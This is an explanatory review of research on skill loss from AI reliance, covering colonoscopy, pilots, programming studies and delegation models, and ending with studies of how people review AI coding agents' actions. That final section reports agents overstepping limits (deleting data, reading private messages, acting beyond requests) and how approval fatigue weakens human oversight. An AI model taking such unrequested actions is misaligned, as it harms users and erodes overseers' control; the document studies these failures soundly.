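Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked suspected growths on the screen and switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 done without it in the three months afterwards. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 endoscopists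 had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the endoscopy study. But that study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never got the AI, so another change at the same time could explain its result.

The mix of patients changed after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. The later patients were somewhat younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. However, the adjustment could not account for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of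 patients.

The examinations with AI give a further reason for doubt. Their detection rate was 25.3%, which was higher than the 22.4% without AI in the same months but lower than the 28.4% before the AI arrived, even though randomized trials have usually found that such systems raise detection. Rates may have fallen both with and without AI because the new patients had fewer adenomas, or because endoscopists had started searching less carefully whether or not the AI was on. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% was also small enough to be due to chance.

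The decline varied a great deal between centers.

| Center | Before AI | After AI, with it switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Rates fell most at the two centers where they started highest. Those centers may have been lucky in the first three months and then returned to their usual rates, or perhaps only good endoscopists had much skill to lose.

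Even if the AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and three months is a short time to lose the ability to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI leaves clinicians less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it, which sounds more like reduced effort. In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest another explanation, which they call skill reallocation. Endoscopists may have given less attention to spotting growths and more to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. Data on how long each endoscopist spent inspecting the bowel would have helped to test these ideas, but the study didn't have them. In the same exchange of letters,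 Budzyń's team described its work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

### What later colonoscopy studies found

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp (a growth, not necessarily an adenoma) of at least 5 mm.

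| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided detection clearly changed from the first phase to the last. But the margin of error is wide, so the results contradict the Polish ones less clearly than they seem to. For the experienced endoscopists, the margin includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

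Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the endoscopists in their own study had stopped. The effect might therefore fade once the AI is gone. But in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) observed endoscopists who also alternated between working with and without AI, because their center had installed it in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and the endoscopists who had started with high detection rates improved. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the same team suggests that these endoscopists may have learned from the AI. Three more years of practice could equally explain the improvement, and the study had no comparison group that never used the AI.

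A temporary lapse in effort fits the Polish and Norwegian results better than a lasting loss of skill, though a change in the Polish patients would also explain them. Any loss also has to be weighed against the AI's benefit while it is in use. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities that received AI devices and fell slightly at the others. The study didn't test how doctors who had used the devices performed without them, and an accompanying editorial warned that the devices could hide trainees' weaknesses until the devices are removed.

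### What pilots keep and what they lose

Medical studies can be skewed by a change in patients, but aviation researchers can give every pilot the same flight in a simulator. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' manual control was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practiced it. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

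Recognizing a failed instrument is a kind of checking. These pilots could still do the physical part of the job but were less reliable at noticing when something was wrong. But the study had no earlier scores for them, so it can't show that they had once been better.

Manual control skills can fade too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a precision approach to a runway by hand. As Gan and Gan report, recent flight practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Pilots weren't randomly assigned to long-haul or short-haul routes, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Low effort is an unlikely explanation, though, because all the pilots knew they were being tested. The results suggest that long experience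 doesn't keep a skill from fading once someone stops using it.

In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, citing an increase in manual handling errors. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

### An accounting firm that didn't notice

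Office workers rarely have their skills tested as pilots do in flight simulators, so those skills can fade unnoticed. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm whose employees had relied for years on software that automated much of the accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. The loss of skill became apparent when the firm stopped using the software and employees struggled with work they had been responsible for all along.

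According to the researchers, growing reliance made both the employees and the firm complacent. Employees paid less attention to what the software was doing, did less to maintain their competence, and assessed its output less carefully. Neither they nor their managers had to notice this, because the software kept producing usable accounts. The researchers reconstructed one firm's history rather than testing skills, so their study can't show how much ability each person lost or how common such cases are. But it covers years, and the employees' difficulties were more than a brief lapse in effort.

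### Four weeks of judging news

Deciding whether a news item is genuine is a form of checking. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) studied 67 people doing this in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged four headlines with images, half of them fake, and then discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer. Afterwards they judged new items alone.

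The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items people discussed with it. On the new items that followed, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Both of these scores come from tests taken just after people had used the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the drop as a decline from before the study started.

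The tests at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, because participants hadn't used the study's chatbot for two weeks. On those tests, accuracy fell by 6.8 points over the month, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 2. The larger decline may therefore reflect tiredness or a short-lived reliance on the chatbot, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge.

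The study also had no control group that judged news for a month without AI. People might have become bored and careless anyway, or the later items might have been harder. The drop was almost entirely in spotting fakes, which fits a loss of vigilance but doesn't show what caused it.

Rani and colleagues classed 18 participants (27%) as people who started out skeptical and came to feel that the AI was teaching them. The paper contrasts this confidence with the falling scores, but the decline it reports is an average for all 67 participants, so these 18 may not have got worse. The classification is also shaky, because the paper uses one participant's comments about having been "fairly passive" to illustrate both the group that grew more skeptical of the AI and the group that grew dependent on it.

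### Learning a programming library with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning a new skill rather than losing one they already had. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. A random half could use a chatbot that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

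The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points, though Shen and Tamkin report it as 17%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code and smallest on questions about reading it. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

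Some people used the chatbot without learning less. After watching the screen recordings, the researchers sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
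| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or verify their code | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 69%, close to the 67% that Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports for the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Strikingly, the people who asked the AI to check their work did worst, though there were only four of them.

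These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI. Better or more curious programmers may ask more about concepts and would have scored well anyway. People also chose how to use the chatbot in the fraction experiment. Those who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of problems alone, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. But those who said they hadn't used it solved 89%, well above the 77% for people who never had a chatbot, so they were probably more able or motivated to begin with.

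The randomized comparison between programmers with and without AI doesn't have this problem, and it is good evidence that AI can reduce what people learn from a first attempt at something new. The programmers took the quiz straight afterwards, so it can't show whether those with AI would have caught up after a few weeks of using the library.

### Checking without being able to do the task

Losing the ability to do a task may not matter if people can still tell when an AI has done it wrong. Checking is sometimes far easier than doing. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

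In other tasks, a person needs much the same knowledge to find an error as to avoid making it. The programmers who learned with AI fell furthest behind the others on the quiz questions about finding errors, which were the ones most like reviewing an AI's code. This is a reason to worry about programmers who supervise AI without having learned to write code, but it isn't proof. The quiz didn't include any code writing, so Shen and Tamkin couldn't test whether people who write code badly also check it badly.

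The skill needed to check an AI's output also depends on the kind of error. If an AI marks a harmless fold in the bowel as a growth, the endoscopist only has to judge the marked spot. If the AI misses a growth, the endoscopist can find the growth only by searching the bowel, which is the original task. Similarly, someone checking a legal brief can easily discover that a cited case doesn't exist, but has to redo the research to discover that an important case is missing. Losing the skill to do a task should therefore make people worse at catching an AI's omissions in particular.

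So an organization can't keep its capacity to check simply by keeping people who approve things, but it may not need to preserve all of the old work. Gan and Gan suggest that simulations, independent diagnosis or specially designed exercises could replace some of it. They add that organizations would have to assess, task by task, whether such exercises reproduce the range of cases people meet in routine work.

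AI may even provide some of the practice. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI did better in their later independent colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. The study looked back at only six endoscopists, so differences in talent could explain the result. A benefit is plausible, though, because an AI that marks a growth the trainee has just overlooked gives immediate feedback on a mistake, unlike a chatbot that supplies the answer before someone has tried the problem. In Norway, however, inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps while the AI was on, but showed no detectable improvement after it was gone, once the researchers allowed for differences between patients.

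## How reliance and skill loss can reinforce each other

Most studies of skill loss compare people who have AI with people who don't, over a few minutes or months. In ordinary work people also choose how much to use AI, and the choice may change as their skill does. Someone who gets worse at a task has more reason to hand it over, and someone who hands it over gets less practice. Researchers haven't followed this loop in real workers for long enough to see where it leads. Three mathematical models from 2026 show where it could lead under certain assumptions, but their numbers are illustrative and were not estimated from data.

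### Two places to end up

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, by Lingxiao Huang and Nisheeth Vishnoi, describes a person who faces a long series of similar tasks, doing some alone and delegating the rest to an AI. The person's skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect work. It grows when they do tasks alone, because they learn from feedback on their mistakes, and decays when they delegate. The share of tasks they delegate, p, rises while the AI does better than they would alone and falls while it does worse.

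In the model, the loss from bad work is (1 − skill)². An AI that did 75% of its tasks perfectly and the rest uselessly would have an average loss of 0.25, equivalent to a skill of 0.5. If it did 96% perfectly, the equivalent skill would be 0.8.

Suppose first that an employer fixes the share of delegated tasks. Skill then settles where learning and decay balance, which is at

θ = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp),

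where Δ is the strength of decay relative to learning. With Δ = 2, a person who delegates 10% of tasks ends up with a skill of 0.82, one who delegates a third with 0.5, and one who delegates half with 0.33. It doesn't matter where they started. More delegation means less skill, but the loss stops at a definite level.

If people instead adjust delegation to results, both quantities move together:

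dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) [(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

Here a is the AI's skill and κ is how fast people change their habits. The first square bracket is learning minus decay, and the second is the person's loss minus the AI's. The factors in front keep skill and delegation between 0 and 1.

This system has two stable outcomes. The person either becomes fully skilled and delegates nothing, or delegates everything and loses the skill. Between these outcomes lies a saddle point, where the person is exactly as good as the AI and delegates just enough to stay that way. Almost any small push leads away from this balance. A boundary runs through the saddle point and separates the starting positions that lead to high skill from those that lead to low skill. The more skill people start with, the more they can delegate without crossing it.

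With an AI skill of 0.5 and Δ = 2, the saddle point lies at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation of 0.33. Someone who starts slightly below both values, with a skill of 0.4 and 30% of tasks delegated, has a learning bracket of 0.7 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.18, so their skill rises. Their delegation bracket is 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11, so they also delegate more. Their average loss is 0.33, compared with 0.36 if they worked alone.

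The improvement doesn't last, because the person practises less as they delegate more. In the equations, at the paper's default speed of adjustment (κ = 3), this person's skill peaks at about 0.43 and then falls towards zero. If the same person had started by delegating 20% of tasks, their skill would have passed the AI's before delegation had grown much, and they would then have relied on it less and less. For someone with a skill of 0.4, the boundary between these two outcomes is at roughly 24% delegation.

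This is path dependence, in which a small initial difference leads to very different results. The divergence would be hard to spot early, since skill and delegation rise at first in both cases. A manager who saw a new employee improving while using AI more could not tell from this which path the employee was on.

### Why better AI enlarges the low-skill region

If the AI's skill is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the saddle point moves to a human skill of 0.8 and a delegation of 0.11. The person who started with a skill of 0.4 and delegated 20% of tasks became highly skilled with the weaker AI, but ends up with low skill with the stronger one. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a better AI never shrinks the set of starting positions that lead to low skill, and that a good enough AI will bring any given starting position into that set.

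People keep delegating more until their skill overtakes the AI's, and a better AI is harder to overtake. Someone who works alone and starts with a skill of 0.4 needs about seven times as long to reach 0.8 as to reach 0.5. Someone with access to the AI delegates more and more during that time, which slows their learning further. Each choice to delegate is sensible for the task at hand, because the AI would do it better, but the person never takes into account the practice they give up.

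An improving AI can also lead people to lose a skill they seemed likely to keep. Someone with a skill of 0.7 who delegates a fifth of their work will delegate less over time if the AI's skill stays at 0.5. If it jumps to 0.8, they will start to delegate more and eventually lose the skill. Overestimating the AI changes people's habits in the same way but doesn't improve their output.

The paper also proves that people who start out worse than the AI and use it will eventually produce worse work than if they had never had it. This result is much weaker than it sounds because it assumes that a person practicing alone keeps improving until their work is perfect, and so overtakes any imperfect AI. If people's unaided skill levelled off at 0.7, they could use an AI with a skill of 0.8 forever and still produce better work than they would without it. The model is therefore better support for the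 claim that people could lose skill than for the claim that their work would suffer.

### The reliability paradox

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) separates how good an AI system is when it works from how often it fails, whereas a single measure of AI skill would combine the two. The paper models a firm whose workers are less capable than its AI but have to take over when the AI fails. The firm chooses engagement, h, the share of the work in which people stay actively involved, for example by reviewing it closely or doing it by hand.

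In this model, engaged workers learn from the AI's failures, at a rate φπh, where π is the AI's failure rate and φ is how much a failure teaches. Disengaged workers lose skill at a rate γ(1 − h). Skill holds steady when these are equal, so the least engagement that prevents a decline is

h = γ / (φπ + γ).

With γ = 0.01 and φ = 0.5, the requirement rises steeply as the AI improves:

| AI failure rate | Least share of work people must stay engaged in |
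|---|---|
| 10% | 17% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 95% |

When failures are rare, people learn little from an hour of engagement but lose as much skill from an hour of disengagement as they would if failures were common. Bauer calls this the "reliability paradox" and credits the result to Singh and colleagues, who had called it the automation paradox. The underlying idea is one of Bainbridge's ironies of automation.

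As the AI becomes more reliable, workers need more engagement to maintain their skill, but the firm has less reason to keep them engaged. Engagement slows production when the AI is better than the worker, and skilled workers are less valuable as a fallback if the AI will rarely fail. Singh and colleagues show that a firm whose workers can't leave will, if anything, keep them less engaged the more reliable it expects the AI to become. Competition for staff can change this. If workers prefer jobs that build their skills and firms can't outbid each other on pay, a firm may keep its stronger workers engaged to attract them.

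The paradox depends heavily on what people learn from. In the formula, they learn nothing by working through a case the AI got right. Bauer also considers what happens if checking a correct output teaches something. If it teaches a tenth as much as handling a failure, then with the same γ and φ, the required engagement rises only from about 10% to 16% as the failure rate falls from 10% to 1%. If it teaches half as much, the required engagement stays below 4%, so the paradox remains in principle but would hardly matter in practice. Singh and colleagues give a more general condition, under which the paradox disappears if people learn only from seeing the AI work.

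Bauer thinks people learn little from correct outputs, and cites the mammography experiment. But that experiment measured how AI suggestions affected radiologists' judgment at the time, not what they learned. Shen and Tamkin's study is more relevant. The quiz scores of the few programmers who used the AI for explanations suggest that people can learn from an AI that is working properly.

Bauer also makes rough calculations for specific occupations, in which radiologists would have to stay engaged in 92% of cases and software developers in 75%. These figures are not estimates, and Bauer set the rate of skill loss in radiology partly from the disputed Polish colonoscopy study. If radiologists learned half as much from checking a scan the AI had read correctly as from handling a failure, their figure would drop to 67%.

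### An organization with an excellent checker

Gan and Gan model an organization whose staff use an automated checker to help find errors. The checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, in outages that last about eight periods on average. In each period, managers decide how much practice and training to pay for. Staff who get none lose 15% of their checking skill per period. The managers foresee this loss and bear the full cost of missed errors, so they are neither complacent nor careless with other people's safety.

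The model compares three checkers that differ only in how informative they are when they work. The table shows the share of errors that staff and checker catch together after a long period without interruptions, and the share that staff catch alone when the checker then fails. The false-alarm rate is 5% throughout.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Caught while it works | Caught when it first fails | After 1 period | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
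|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organization catches nearly all errors while the checker is working. When the checker first fails, staff catch only about a fifth of errors, compared with the 12.6% that people with no relevant training would catch.

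The managers let staff skills decline because the checker and the staff look for the same errors. If the checker already finds nearly all of them, a more skilled reviewer ordinarily adds little, and practice is no longer worth the effort. This reasoning wouldn't hold if a better tool made expert judgment more valuable, as some tools do. It also wouldn't hold if people mattered only when the checker failed, because improving how it performs the rest of the time wouldn't change the value of their skill.

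Managers who bear only part of the harm from errors keep even less reserve capacity to catch them. With the intermediate checker, an organization that bears 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it.

After ten periods, the best-equipped organization has recovered to only six points behind the worst-equipped one, but an average interruption is over by then. The model also assumes that new training takes effect in the next period, which is optimistic for a skill such as diagnosing faults in complex software.

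Gan and Gan treat slower training in a separate calculation. Suppose the staff need a skill level of 1 to meet their target for catching errors, they lose 10% of their skill per period, and training that starts when the checker fails first helps four periods later. If they begin at exactly 1, their skill falls to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 before the training helps. To stay above 1 throughout, they must begin at

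1 / 0.9³ = 1.372.

A promise to retrain people when the checker fails is therefore no substitute for skill they already have. The extra skill they need grows quickly with the delay before training helps. If that delay were eight periods, they would need a starting skill level of about 2.1. They need less if training that is already scheduled takes effect in time, if outside experts can step in, or if checking by hand during the interruption restores some skill.

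### How much depends on the assumptions

All three models assume that people lose skills they don't use, but the rate of loss could be anywhere from negligible to severe. It may also differ between skills, since airline pilots' manual control seems to have declined less than their thinking. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the rate strongly affects how much people can delegate before their skill declines. With an AI skill of 0.8 and strong decay (Δ = 2), someone as good as the AI starts to lose skill if they delegate more than 11% of their tasks. With weak decay (Δ = 0.1), the threshold is 71%.

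The models also leave out the effect of past skill. In them, an expert whose skill has fallen to 0.2 relearns no faster than a beginner at 0.2. But people who once knew something well often relearn it faster than beginners learn it, so lost skill may be less permanent than the low-skill outcome suggests.

Huang and Vishnoi found that if people learn from the work they delegate, the low-skill outcome becomes less severe but doesn't disappear. With an AI skill of 0.8 and Δ = 2, a person who delegates everything settles at a skill of 0.4 instead of 0 if learning from the AI is as strong as decay. Someone better than the AI gets worse by imitating it. Huang and Vishnoi also found the same two outcomes when they added random variation to people's judgments of the AI, or gave people several skills that decayed at different rates. The result therefore doesn't depend on one equation, but every version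 of the model assumes that people respond to short-run results and lose skill by delegating.

The models also don't specify how long a period lasts in real time. In Gan and Gan's example, staff who stop practicing keep 85% of their skill after one period. If a period is a year, a refresher course could fix the slow decline, but if it is a month, staff have only 14% of their skill left after a year. An employer therefore can't use the models to judge how soon to worry.

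People may not adjust their habits as smoothly as the equations require. Some delegate to save time even when the AI does worse than they would, and others follow a rule, such as delegating a fixed share of their work. With a fixed share, losing skill doesn't lead to more delegation, so skill again has only one resting point.

Huang and Vishnoi propose testing the idea by recording how much people delegate and regularly giving them randomly chosen tasks to do without AI. If the idea is right, people who start on opposite sides of the estimated boundary should drift apart over time, and those who start on the same side should end up alike. Huang and Vishnoi have so far illustrated the method only with synthetic data. Gan and Gan's model would be hard to defend if people who practiced less kept their ability to catch errors, or if a little cheap training was enough to preserve it.

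### When lost skill does no harm

One could object that it doesn't matter if people can no longer do the work, as long as the AI remains available and keeps getting the answers right.

Huang and Vishnoi's numbers support the objection. In their model, where a lower loss means better work, someone who starts with a skill of 0.4 has a loss of 0.36 working alone. If they slide into delegating everything to an AI with a skill of 0.8, their own skill disappears, but the loss falls to 0.04, one-ninth of what it was.

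The answer changes if the AI is sometimes missing. Compare this fully dependent person with someone who always keeps delegation at 20%, and so holds their skill at 0.67. With Δ = 2, their losses are:

| | AI available | AI unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates everything | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Delegates 20% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The dependent person does better overall as long as the AI is unavailable less than about 6% of the time, or three weeks a year. If mistakes during an outage do ten times as much harm, the limit falls to 0.6%, or about two days a year. The parameters are invented, so the exact figures mean little, but they show that the objection can be right for an ordinary task and wrong for a dangerous one with the same AI.

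Gan and Gan's example supports the same conclusion. Over a long run that includes interruptions, the organization with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors and the one with the worst misses 15.0%. During interruptions, however, the organization with the best checker misses more errors, 41.3% against 23.0%. If both kept the same habits, the better checker would make things worse overall only if errors during interruptions were more than about 2.7 times as harmful as other errors, or that much more common. That could happen if a software change both disabled the checker and introduced new faults, or if an attacker waited for the checker to fail, since staff catch the fewest errors then.

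It is harder to be sure that the AI keeps getting the answers right. Gan and Gan's model covers failures that people recognize, such as an outage. If the AI gets worse without an obvious failure, a person who has lost the skill may be unable to tell. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, even perfect information wouldn't lead a completely unskilled person back to independent work, because almost any AI would do better than they could.

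So the objection is strongest when mistakes soon become obvious from their results, or when someone can check the work without the lost skill. It is also strong when the work can safely wait. Gan and Gan note that an organization may need little or no human reserve if it has a second good checker, or can suspend the service until the first one is back. Staff can also catch more errors during an interruption by rejecting more outputs, though this raises the false-alarm rate. With the best checker, raising that rate from 5% to 20% increases detection at the first failure from 21.5% to 50.6%, without any extra skill. None of this helps much if a decision is urgent and only an expert could see that it is wrong.

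Skill loss can harm employees even when it does not harm their employer. In Singh and colleagues' model, workers carry their skill from job to job, and their wages depend on it. A firm may sensibly decide that it no longer needs people who can work without AI, and so leave its staff less able to earn a living elsewhere.

Keeping some skill in reserve may not be expensive. Gan and Gan calculated the cost of always having staff who could catch at least half of the errors during an interruption. With the best checker, this requirement raised the organization's total cost per period, including the harm from missed errors, from 0.70 to 0.81. With the intermediate checker the total was 1.20, so the organization was better off buying the best checker and paying for staff to practice.

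## How well people review the actions of AI agents

Gan and Gan's organizations are theoretical, but programmers already choose between reviewing an AI agent's actions themselves and leaving the review to an automated checker. In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison of the two. People caught about one in seven dangerous commands, and the checker caught almost nine in ten. This result needs careful scrutiny because Anthropic sells the checker.

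### What a reviewer has to read

An agent may show its user a plan before it starts, permission prompts while it works (typically to run a command or change a file), and the finished work at the end. It can run hundreds of commands and file operations in one session. A user who spent 20 seconds understanding each of 200 prompts would need more than an hour, and the agent would be idle while they read.

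Reviewers usually want the agent to finish the job, and reading carefully delays that. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster. Approval fatigue is the decline in reviewers' attention as approval prompts pile up.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing only the finished work isn't enough, because agents can take damaging or irreversible actions along the way. Reviewing only at the end would avoid the interruptions, but a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code the agent hands over.

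Even an attentive reviewer may not be able to tell from an approval prompt whether an action is safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action (some reports involved both). For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. People mostly report agents that did harm, so these counts can't show how often review fails.

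*Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests automated approvers on pairs of tasks that have the same request and command but differ in whether a tool in the workspace is harmful. Approvers that relied on the text blocked the command in both tasks. A person who read only the command, however carefully, would also be unable to tell the two tasks apart.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who worked on code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

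Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that reads each proposed action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The published totals and overlaps give the full breakdown.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked it** | 137 | 800 | 937 (89.0%) |
| **Classifier allowed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 (13.6%) | 910 | 1,053 |

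If either the tester or the classifier could have stopped a command, they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone.

If testers had spotted the commands the classifier missed at the same rate as the rest, they would have caught about 17 of those 116 instead of six. This gap matters because a second reviewer is most useful for finding errors that the first one overlooks.

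Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The difference fits approval fatigue, and the older experiments also found that people were more likely to miss a single failure late in the session. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been approving them quickly from the start.

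Fatigue also accounts for few of the misses. The detection rate was only 17% among testers who saw the command early, before they had much time to get tired, compared with 13.6% overall.

Perhaps the testers didn't care, since they were not working on their own projects and a dangerous command can do little harm in a disposable environment. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But people who know they are being evaluated might be more careful than usual, and the commands were meant to be obvious.

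The published results also omit how often testers rejected harmless commands. Claude Code users reject about 3% of prompts in ordinary use. If the testers rejected harmless commands at that rate, they were roughly four and a half times as likely to reject a dangerous one, which would mean they were not clicking entirely at random.

### Would a careful reviewer do better?

The test compares the classifier with typical reviewers, not careful ones. In an earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic acknowledged in the post that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

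In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user might have written "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) without meaning that the agent could overwrite the project's history. The person who gave the instruction should be better able than the classifier to judge what it covered. The testers had little chance to use this advantage, because the planted command was clearly dangerous.

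*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) analyzed data from 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and only 5.9% of the necessary ones. Most of them allowed one harmless unrequested action, a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, they blocked 68% of the unrequested ones.

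People can review an agent's actions much better than Anthropic's testers did, at least under easier conditions. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including any amount or recipient. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third concerned something unrequested, whereas the testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's participants had also just answered questions about what they would allow an assistant to do, which probably made them think about permissions.

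Fewer prompts didn't make people stricter, however. A second group of 44 people saw only the ten actions that an AI model had flagged, which included all seven unrequested ones. They approved those seven 46% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action.

The classifier's 89% measures commands blocked rather than harm prevented. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route, but it may also ask the user for approval. If users approve as readily as Yan's second group did, some dangerous actions will still happen.

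A third group could set standing rules in advance, but mostly chose to have the assistant ask them each time. Before the simulated day began, these participants had also said which actions an assistant should never take. Such an action later came up in a prompt in 56 cases, and they approved it in 24, so an approval was not a reliable guide to what they had wanted beforehand. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or agreeing in the moment may have been easier.

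### What developers report

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

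The survey asked about seven types of request, so "at least one type" is an easy threshold to meet. Developers most often approved without a close look when an agent asked to use the internet or connected tools, which may be reasonable. But 21% often did the same when an agent asked to read passwords or other sensitive files.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven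 types of action.

Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One developer they interviewed had worried about permissions at first, but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring".

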